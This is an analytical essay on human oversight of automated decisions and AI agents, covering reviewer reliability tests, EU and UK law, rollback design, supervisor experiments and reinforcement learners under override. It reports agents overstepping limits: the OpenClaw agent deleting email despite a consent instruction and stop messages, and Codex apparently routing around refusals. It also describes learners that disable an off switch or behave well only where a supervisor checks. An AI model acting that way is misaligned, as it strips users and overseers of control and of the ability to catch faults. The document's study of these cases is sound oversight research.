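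A rough calculation using results from Anthropic's testers suggests that asking less often can help even when reviewers are much less reliable. If fatigue did cause the share of dangerous commands they caught to fall from 17% to 5%, a filter that kept them fresh would be an improvement as long as it cleared less than about 70% of those commands, since 30% of 17% is about 5%. But even if the filter cleared no dangerous commands, they would still catch only 17%, so shortening the queue would not be enough.

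### Testing a sign-off with planted errors

An organisation can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on data from elsewhere. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes that a bank should be able to claim that people approve an agent's actions only if approval records show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. Software that requires a click is not enough. Under the proposal, if reviewers approve by reflex, the bank should classify the agent as one that works largely on its own.

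Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting errors. The software would occasionally insert a proposal containing an error that matters, and if a reviewer approved it, the software would stop it from taking effect. For instance, a lending agent might propose to record an applicant's annual income as her monthly income. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch estimates *h*, which can't be estimated from the rejection rate alone. Their suggestion is untested, but Anthropic's study used much the same method.

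For each planted error, the organisation should record whether the reviewer caught it, how long she took and how many requests she had already handled that day. It should also record what she did with the correct proposals around it, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Decision time is useful mainly for detecting reviews that were too quick. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, but a proposal may stay on the screen for a minute because the reviewer is on the phone. Edits are better evidence of attention, since a reviewer has to read a proposal to improve it, though a good system may leave little to edit.

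To exclude a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, reviewers must catch 59 planted errors in a row, just as an agent needs 59 clean actions. If one proposal in 200 is a planted error, that takes 11,800 proposals. A reviewer who handles 100 a day would need almost six months of working days. A team of ten would need about 12 days, but the test would then measure only the team's average miss rate. Planting errors more often gives a faster answer, but reviewers who meet an error every hour will look harder than usual.

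An organisation can also use the pattern of missed errors to choose a remedy. If reviewers catch most errors in the morning and few in the afternoon, it should shorten their queues or give them breaks. If they miss as many on the first proposal as on the hundredth, it should change what the screen shows them or check whether they know enough to judge the proposals.

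## When does a signature count as a human decision in law?

Some legal protections, such as the right to have a person reconsider a decision, apply only if a machine made the decision. A bank that wants to avoid them therefore has a reason to make an employee sign the loan refusals its software proposes. If she signs without opening the file, the refusal is formally a person's decision, but the outcome would have been the same without her.

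### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards.

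The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the article's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

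Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, and the CJEU took them in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to cover calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, and the Court considered that enough.
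3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score is too low.

The Court concluded that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the recipient "draws strongly". It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law provided one.

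The ruling places the duty to comply on the scoring agency, SCHUFA, as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. A lender that follows scores almost automatically can't change this by having an employee sign each refusal. But the result depends on a factual finding about what lenders do, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If a lender looked closely at income and savings and often lent to people with low scores, the same score might not be a decision.

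The Court did not rule on whether the lender's own refusal was also automated. Nor did it consider an organisation whose employees review its own software's proposals. The Court's concern that neither company could give an explanation is weaker in that case, since one organisation has all the information. The finding about "almost all cases" applies more easily. Poland's job counsellors, who changed 0.58% of the categories the algorithm assigned, would have had trouble showing that the algorithm did not determine the outcome. That would be so even if most of the categories were right, because the Court considered how much the score determined refusals, not whether the banks were wise to follow it.

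Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the general ban with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this would make automated decisions easier. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. However, that draft is not a reliable sign of what will happen to Article 22. It also dropped a narrower definition of personal data, which was back in the position the Council approved on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The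 European Parliament had not adopted a position by then, and on 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 22 is about whether a person took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about whether a person could oversee the system at all. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

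- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias
- disregard or override an output
- interrupt the system

Overriding one output and stopping the system are different powers. A recruiter who sees a good applicant rejected can override that rejection. If she finds that the software rejects every applicant with a foreign degree, she needs to stop it before it processes more applications.

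Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts unless a person vetoes its decision could comply if the overseer has a real chance to intervene. The developer controls only part of what makes oversight work. It can supply an override button, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must clear in a day. Article 26 therefore requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Some must also describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

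These duties do not apply yet. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), an amendment that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built in as safety components and covered by sector-specific EU laws. Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Neither law has separate rules for AI agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that screens CVs is high-risk and also raises Article 22 questions. The paper reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, although a technical standard on human oversight was being drafted.

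### Meaningful involvement in the UK and a clinician's decision in California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets organisations make significant automated decisions in more situations, as long as they inform the person, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A UK company therefore has less need than before to present an automated decision as a human one, although doing so would still free it from these safeguards.

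California has a more specific rule for health insurance. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed a batch of such denials without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could hardly have considered any of these.

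The Californian rule is easier to enforce than a general test of meaningful involvement because it specifies what the clinician must review. An inspector can check whether she opened the patient's history more easily than whether she thought about it.

### Turning the duties into tests

The EDPS recommended in its 2025 paper that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decisions are automated. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds practical detail for EU institutions assessing themselves. Other organisations can use it too, but it is not a test of legal compliance. The table groups some of its items under five headings and adds a possible test for each.

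| The reviewer needs | Items in the checklist | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A job description that mentions overriding; power to halt the system without reprisal | Compare the appraisals of reviewers who override often and rarely |
| Time | A maximum workload per shift; no other tasks during reviews | Compare the minutes available per case with the time it takes to read one |
| Information | A plain-language summary of the system's reasoning; confidence scores | Ask reviewers to explain some of the proposals they approved |
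| Competence | Training on known failures; occasional decisions without the system | Plant errors and count how many reviewers catch |
| Records | A log of every override; regular samples of other decisions | See whether an outsider can reconstruct why a reviewer approved a proposal |

Dividing the length of a reviewer's shift by the number of cases shows how much time she had for each. A reviewer with 200 cases in a seven-hour shift has about two minutes per case. If reading a file takes ten minutes, she can't have fully reviewed most of the cases she signed, however competent she is.

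A reviewer may have all five and still approve bad proposals because her employer prefers it. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The participants followed the unfair recommendations as readily as the fair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

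Performance targets can have the same effect. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients reported, and demanded repayment when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number issued. Managers at naviHealth reportedly applied similar pressure. The checklist's ban on reprisals may not prevent this, since a manager can discourage overrides without punishing any particular one.

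### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws of this kind can do harm even when organisations obey them. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that a person has discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

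Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. An agency can avoid a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer, though the SCHUFA judgment partly closed this loophole the following year. Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. US judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and the results were harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Green argues that requiring meaningful involvement doesn't solve the problem either, because explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training.

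Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This gives reviewers a reason to disagree for the sake of it. If 2 of every 100 proposals are bad and a reviewer overrides 5 to show her independence, at least 3 of those overrides are mistakes. By contrast, the EDPS checklist says that a system which needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be in use. An organisation could therefore face criticism for either a low or a high override rate.

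The second criticism is that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if a score may change one, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the errors and biases that worried the court.

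Reviewers can also take the blame for decisions made above them. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual decision to the decision to use an algorithm at all. In the first stage of this *institutional oversight*, the agency must justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how accurate and transparent the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. If it plans to rely on reviewers, it must show by experiment that they can do the job, ideally testing laypeople first and then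 the professionals who will use the system. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can refuse permission. For local government, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

### The case for keeping individual review

Green would keep human review but wants governments to stop assuming that it works. The evidence on overrides supports much of this. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and few of Anthropic's testers stopped the dangerous command. But a tenth of the judges did better, and hotline staff in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. The evidence shows that reviewers often fail, but not that they fail in every setting, which is a reason to test them in each one.

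Individual review can also deal with facts that nobody could have anticipated when approving the algorithm. A council can examine an algorithm's average accuracy, but it can't know that a particular job seeker is homeless and that the form has no box for it. Nor could it have foreseen the faulty database queries in Allegheny County. Green's proposal includes monitoring after adoption, but monitoring detects patterns, which may become visible only after many wrong decisions. Checking a sample of decisions has a similar weakness. The EDPS notes that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, leaving the people affected with no immediate way to have them corrected.

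A person harmed by a mistake also needs somebody with the power to correct it. Article 22 provides for this under two of its exceptions, but often only after the decision. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the harm may already have happened. If a bank refuses a mortgage in March and reverses itself in April, the seller may have found another buyer. In such cases, a review before the refusal takes effect helps more than a right to appeal, provided the reviewer examines the case.

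The two kinds of oversight also address different objections. If facial recognition is unacceptable because it allows mass surveillance, a reviewer who removes every false match doesn't make it acceptable, and only an institution can refuse to use it. But when a sound credit model misjudges one applicant, an employee who can change the decision can help her faster than a public hearing.

Keeping individual review is defensible only if someone keeps checking that it works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* sets the same condition and warns that untested oversight could leave people worse off. A bank could plant errors among its loan proposals and publish how many its reviewers catch. If they catch few, the bank should treat its refusals as automated, even if a person signs them, and give applicants the protections Article 22 was meant to secure, namely an explanation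 and the right to contest the decision.

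## Do these models fit AI agents that change their plans?

The models of override cost and timing come mostly from factory schedules, rosters and weather decisions, where a plan stays the same until somebody changes it, but an AI agent revises its own plan as it works. Nannini and colleagues count this as one of the defining features of an agent, which evaluates the results of its actions and may then retry, change its approach or pass the problem on.

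The scheduling models make five assumptions:

- The proposal stays the same after the reviewer approves it.
- The reviewer knows when it will take effect.
- She knows how the cost of an override will change before then.
- She can judge each proposal separately.
- Stopping leaves everything in a safe state.

A ward roster satisfies all five assumptions reasonably well. A Saturday shift stays on Saturday after approval, everyone knows its date, and the manager can usually guess the consequences of changing it at short notice. Moving one nurse affects a few colleagues at most, and the manager can see the resulting gap on the screen. An AI agent can violate all five assumptions, though some of its actions still fit them.

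### A software release from draft to full rollout

The models fit best when an agent's work affects the outside world at a definite moment. A reviewer can easily stop a payment before it leaves the bank, but afterwards she needs the recipient to send the money back. Sending an email or releasing software has the same kind of commit point. The models still fit however often the agent changes its plan before that point, as long as the payment or message can't change between approval and execution.

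In an invented example, an agent rewrites the program that calculates sales tax for an online shop with 4,000 orders a day. Staff spend $100 testing each version. The new version stores orders in a format that the old one can't read, so going back means converting every order taken since the change, at $1 each. If the new version contains a tax error, it will cost the shop $10,000 when the invoices go out at the end of the month, unless the shop goes back to the old version before then.

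| Stage | What an override has to undo or repeat | Disruption cost | Override if the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Nothing outside the agent's own copy | $0 | 0% |
| Testing finished | The tests | $100 | 1% |
| Partial rollout, after one day with 5% of customers | The tests and 200 orders | $300 | 3% |
| Full rollout, after one more day | The tests and 4,200 orders | $4,300 | 43% |

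The last column applies the threshold rule, ignoring any personal cost to the reviewer. During drafting, any doubt justifies a change. After the full rollout, the disruption cost grows by $4,000 a day and passes $10,000 midway through the third day. After that, reverting isn't worthwhile even if the reviewer is certain of the error, and the shop has to correct the new version in place or accept the loss from the mistake.

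The best moment for a final sign-off is the end of the partial rollout, when an override still costs only $300 and the reviewer can check 200 real orders. If the error affects one order in 100, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will show it. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. Extending the partial rollout to ten days would raise the 18% to 86%, but would also increase the disruption cost to $2,100.

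The models work here because people keep the version fixed after testing and decide when each stage begins. If the agent could edit the program after the tests or extend the rollout on its own, the table would no longer describe what the reviewer was approving.

### What can change after approval

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another. The effect of a command can also change after a user approves it. For example, if a user allows an agent to run a test script and the agent later edits the script, the same permission covers the edited code.

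The timing is also uncertain. An agent chooses the order of its steps, and a step it had planned for the end may come next if an earlier one fails. A user who means to check which old files will be deleted may have an hour to do so or a few seconds. The agent can solve this problem by asking for consent just before it deletes the files, but then the user loses the advantage of an early review.

The cost of reversing an action may depend on facts that the reviewer can't see. In the reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, recovery was easy in 31% of the cases with a known outcome and took substantial effort in 29%. In the rest, at least some of the data was permanently lost. If an agent overwrites a file, the date makes little difference to whether the user can restore it, which may take seconds when version control has a copy and may be impossible when it doesn't.

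The damage can also grow before anyone notices. In 68% of the cases where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the damage at once, but about one in ten found out only later, when the agent may already have built further work on the damaged files.

### When steps depend on one another

Suppose an agent renames a field in a customer database and then changes 20 programs to use the new name. Each edit is small and looks harmless. But if the new name turns out to be a mistake, the user has to reverse all 20 edits as well as the renaming. Overriding the first step becomes more work as the agent builds on it, and the agent may make all 20 edits in only a few minutes.

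If the agent is stopped halfway, with ten programs changed and ten unchanged, half of them look for a field that no longer exists and the shop breaks. The shop worked before the agent started and would work again once it finished. Disruption cost therefore doesn't simply rise over time, and a user who dislikes the change may do better to let the agent finish all 20 edits and then reverse them together.

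A refusal can also lead the agent to try something else. Salerno and colleagues also report a developer's experience with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After he had refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and he felt that it had found a way round his refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may legitimately find an alternative that respects the user's limits, but the developer couldn't tell whether Codex had done so.

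Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which the rules on an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to its general-purpose commands. For example, an agent barred from opening a file with the built-in reader could still print the file's contents with an ordinary system command.

The threshold rule can take this into account. Suppose a refusal costs *c*, a harmful action loses *L*, and there is a chance *s* that the agent causes the same harm by another route after a refusal. If the reviewer thinks the action is harmful with probability *q*, approving it costs *qL* on average and refusing it costs *c* + *qsL*. She should refuse when

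*q* > *c*/((1 − *s*)*L*)

With *c* at $20 and *L* at $100, the threshold is 20% if the agent gives up after a refusal. It rises to 40% if the agent finds another harmful route half the time, and to 100% if it does so 80% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewer doesn't see the second attempt. If the agent has to ask again, she can refuse again, but she has to read another request.

### An agent that kept deleting email

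On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that an AI agent called OpenClaw had begun rapidly deleting her email, although she had told it to "confirm before acting". She wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and said she had to run to her computer. Her screenshots show her ordering the agent to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

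Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks (The Daily Star, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). She then gave it her real inbox, which she later called a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She believes the larger inbox triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the record of a long session to fit the amount of text the model can handle at once. She thinks her instruction to ask first was lost in the process.

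Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Ahmed quotes a speaker who said it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. All these accounts rest on Yue's posts, and nobody has independently confirmed that compaction was the cause.

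If Yue's explanation is right, her consent rule was only a sentence in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Yan draws the same lesson from the case. In 28 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user's instruction had also dropped out of a long session. In 38, the agent still had the instruction and ignored it. A more obedient model would help only when the instruction is still there. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's apology to Yue, in which it promised that it wouldn't happen again, but a promise made in the same conversation could be lost in the same way.

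Her attempts to stop it had a similar weakness, because they were messages that the agent itself had to act on. A reliable stop control has to work outside the agent, for example by ending the program or withdrawing its access to the mailbox. The user also has to be able to reach it quickly. If an agent deletes two emails a second and the user needs a minute to get to her computer, it deletes another 120 after she decides to stop it. This matters less if the agent moves them to a trash folder than if it deletes them permanently.

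If the size of the real inbox caused the problem, the test inbox could not have revealed it. Even many clean runs on small tasks would not have revealed it, so they would have been a poor reason to give the agent more freedom on a large task.

### Rollback and staged execution

A *checkpoint* here is a saved state that the user or the agent can return to, and returning to it is called *rollback*. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, saves a checkpoint after every command by default. It then shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can roll back and try another way. In tests on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, they treated the changes as part of the job.

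The user could still reject those changes because YoloFS uses *staged execution*, which holds all changes back until she accepts them. If she discards the session, her original files are unchanged, even if she stopped the agent partway through a long series of edits. This largely restores the assumption that stopping is safe, at least for files.

Rollback can, however, discard good work along with the mistake. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 and then does 15 good steps, returning to the checkpoint before step 5 discards those 15 steps too. The user may prefer to repair the mistake by hand.

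Neither method works once the effects leave the system. Restoring a shop's database doesn't return a payment or make customers forget an email. The agent can then only take a compensating action, such as a refund or an apology, which can also go wrong. Designers also can't make every action provisional, because an agent that needs a supplier's reply before it can continue has to actually send the email.

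Provisional changes can also become outdated. While an agent's edits wait for the user, a colleague may change the same files, and edits that were correct when made may no longer fit. This becomes more likely the longer the software holds them.

### Asking again when the plan changes

When an agent changes its plan after approval, the software can require a new sign-off. The simplest method is to record exactly what the reviewer approved, such as the tested version of a program or the recipient and amount of a payment, and refuse to carry out anything else. This makes the proposal fixed again, and it suits actions with a clear commit point.

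Requiring new approval whenever a command differs from the instructions would be tedious for a whole task. Only two of the 144 commands in Taneja and Weber's test matched the instructions word for word, so this rule would have required 142 new approvals, most of them probably pointless. It is more practical to ask again only when the possible effects grow, for instance before the agent writes to a new recipient, spends more or deletes something permanently.

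Such a rule still misses some important changes. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Software can detect some of the extra changes by comparing them with the approved limits. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may do the wrong work without exceeding any limit.

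Salerno and colleagues recommend that limits stay in force when the plan changes, and that users be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. An agent told not to read one password file can still look for the password elsewhere, so a user can instead forbid any action that requires the password. This broader ban reduces *s* in the formula above, so a refusal is more likely to achieve something. But it may also block harmless ways of finishing the job, and the software has to work out which actions would need the password.

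These models also suggest that the approval prompt should show whether and how the user can reverse an action, so that she knows at least part of the cost curve when she decides. This information has to come from the system that stores the files or handles the payments, because an agent can't report damage it hasn't detected.

### Holding one action while other work continues

An agent that asks a person for approval usually has to wait for the answer, but it can meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on that answer. For example, an agent organising a conference can compile the guest list while it waits for approval to pay for the venue.

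It can also do some work that does depend on the answer, if the work is cheap to repeat. Let *r* be the chance that the reviewer refuses, *w* the cost of redoing the work after a refusal, and *d* the cost of delaying it until she answers. The agent should go ahead if

*rw* < *d*

Suppose there is a 10% chance of refusal and waiting costs $30. Redrafting the invitations with another address would cost $50, so drafting them now loses $5 on average, and the agent should go ahead. Printing them costs $2,000, so printing now would lose $200 on average, and the agent should wait.

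Two tasks that seem independent may draw on the same budget or edit the same file without the agent or the user realising it. An action held for approval can also go out of date, for instance if a venue raises its price, so the software has to check the details again before it acts on an approval.

The agent can also raise the override cost while the reviewer is thinking. Each draft that assumes she will agree adds work to redo if she refuses, so by the end of the day she may approve a venue she would have rejected in the morning. The calculation therefore has to cover all the dependent work together. Ten small jobs, each worth doing on its own, may together put more pressure on the reviewer than she should face. It helps if the prompt lists what the agent has already built on the expected answer.

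YoloFS has a limited form of selective holding that makes sensitive reads, but not ordinary edits, wait for the user. Wu and colleagues collected answers on what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, and more than half were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Staging and selective holding provide much of this for files, but less for actions that reach other people.

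### One chance to intervene before an irreversible action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervisor can rescue an agent's work by stepping in just before an irreversible action. All the supervisors were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer. For example, they handled compensation for late deliveries, which required finding the current policy among outdated ones and subtracting earlier refunds. The supervisor saw the work so far and the agent's next action before every refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, and before the agent declared the task finished. It could let the action proceed or, at most once per run, replace it with a different one, but it couldn't send the agent advice. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisor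 didn't know which were which.

Because the office was simulated, the researchers could restore it to the exact state it was in before the supervisor stepped in. They let the agent continue from there five times with the replacement action and five times with its original action. If it succeeded four times with the replacement and once with the original, the intervention scored 60 points. This comparison excludes successes the agent would have achieved anyway. The net score also deducts five points for every intervention as a penalty for interrupting the agent.

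| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | Interventions on the 25 successful runs | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

A single change at a commit point rescued many runs under every supervisor, even though the agents then continued on their own. The difference between the top two supervisors is too small to be reliable. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is a small model that anyone can download.

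Canale and Soulis also gave four of the supervisors the same failed runs afterwards, told them that the agent had failed, and let them choose any step to correct. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points this way, 14.5 more than when it supervised live. The other three showed no reliable difference between the two conditions. In live supervision, GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent look something up instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. The agent could then make the same mistake later, when the supervisor had no intervention left. This again shows the option value of waiting, since a supervisor that uses its only override early can't use it later, when the error is clear.

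The results probably overstate how well the supervisors would perform in practice. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agents repeated consistently, and 71% of the runs were heading for failure, so stepping in was usually right. If only 5 runs in 100 were going to fail, GPT-6 Luna would interrupt about 30 sound runs at the same rate of false alarms. Interrupting sound runs did almost no harm in this simulation, but it might in a real office. The 62 failures also came from just three small models, and one model produced 41 of them. Finally, the simulated office was restored only to measure the results, and a real retailer couldn't rerun events after sending a wrong refund.

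A person in the same position would also face a long queue. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 872 checks over the 87 runs and intervened 61 times. A company could use such a model as a filter and send a person only the 61 actions it would replace. The experiment did not test whether a person would then make better decisions than the model or just approve its corrections.

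## How does a learning system respond to being overridden?

An override corrects one proposal, but if the system is later trained on it, it affects later proposals too. For example, if a vendor retrains its rostering software on the changes that ward managers make, the software may stop proposing nurses who lack the right skills. It may also learn patterns that nobody meant to teach it, such as which weeks managers are too busy to object.

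*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a finished system from the process that created it. A thermostat won't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Likewise, a trained program whose settings no longer change generally won't adapt to overrides, but its next version may. An AI agent can replan after a refusal without training, but the effect ends with the session unless something stores a record of the refusal.

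### The chosen action and the executed action

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. In each state *s*, the program chooses an action *a* according to its *policy* π, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends only on *s*, *a* and chance. It tries to maximise total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

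This model assumes that the program's chosen action is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function

P_A(*a* | π, *s*)

which gives the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the program's policy is π. Without a reviewer, this is just the policy's own probability of choosing *a*. With one, the two can differ. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who first tests how the program behaves elsewhere.

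Suppose a program can propose option A, worth 10, or option B, worth 5. Reviewers replace A with an outcome worth 2 in 80% of cases and never replace B. Proposing A therefore yields an average of

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

A learner that takes overrides into account proposes B. One that ignores them still proposes A, because A is worth 10 whenever it goes ahead. If reviewers replaced A less than 62.5% of the time, both learners would propose A.

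The kind of learner a developer gets can depend on what the training log records. If the log lists the executed action, the 80% of cases with a replacement count as evidence about the replacement, and the estimate for A stays at 10. If it lists the proposed action, those cases count as evidence about A, and its estimate falls to 3.6. Langlois and Everitt point out that developers can use this choice to make the same algorithm ignore a modification or account for it, as long as the modification depends only on what the policy does in the current state.

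### Four algorithms under supervision

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms, in each case recording the executed action. Q-learning values an action as if the program's best choices will follow it, and Virtual Sarsa as if the current policy's choices will. Both ignore overrides, and Langlois and Everitt prove that both settle on the policy that would be best without overrides, provided they try every action in every state often enough.

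Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action actually executed, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action. In the example above, it would still propose A. At an earlier step, though, it would take a guaranteed 4 rather than enter that choice, which it values at only 3.6. An evolution strategy tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most, so it accounts for every override and proposes B.

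The first experiment gave each algorithm a choice between doing a task in simulation or in reality. The reward had a flaw that the program could exploit. Honest work earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Before letting the program act in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy and, if it exploited the flaw there, aborted the real task at a cost of 3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended the same way:

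| Algorithm | Chosen setting | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward in chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

The evolution strategy scored highest by behaving well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low scores, because the supervisor keeps catching them misbehaving and can see that the reward is wrong.

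Two other tests show the drawback of ignoring modifications. In one, a program could disable an off switch that might interrupt it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa generally left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

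It is better for a program to ignore overrides when it learns if they are a safety limit it shouldn't try to escape, or if supervision will end after training. A car that learns to rely on an instructor to keep it on the road will be dangerous without one. Adapting is better when something lasting, such as a damaged motor, changes the program's actions.

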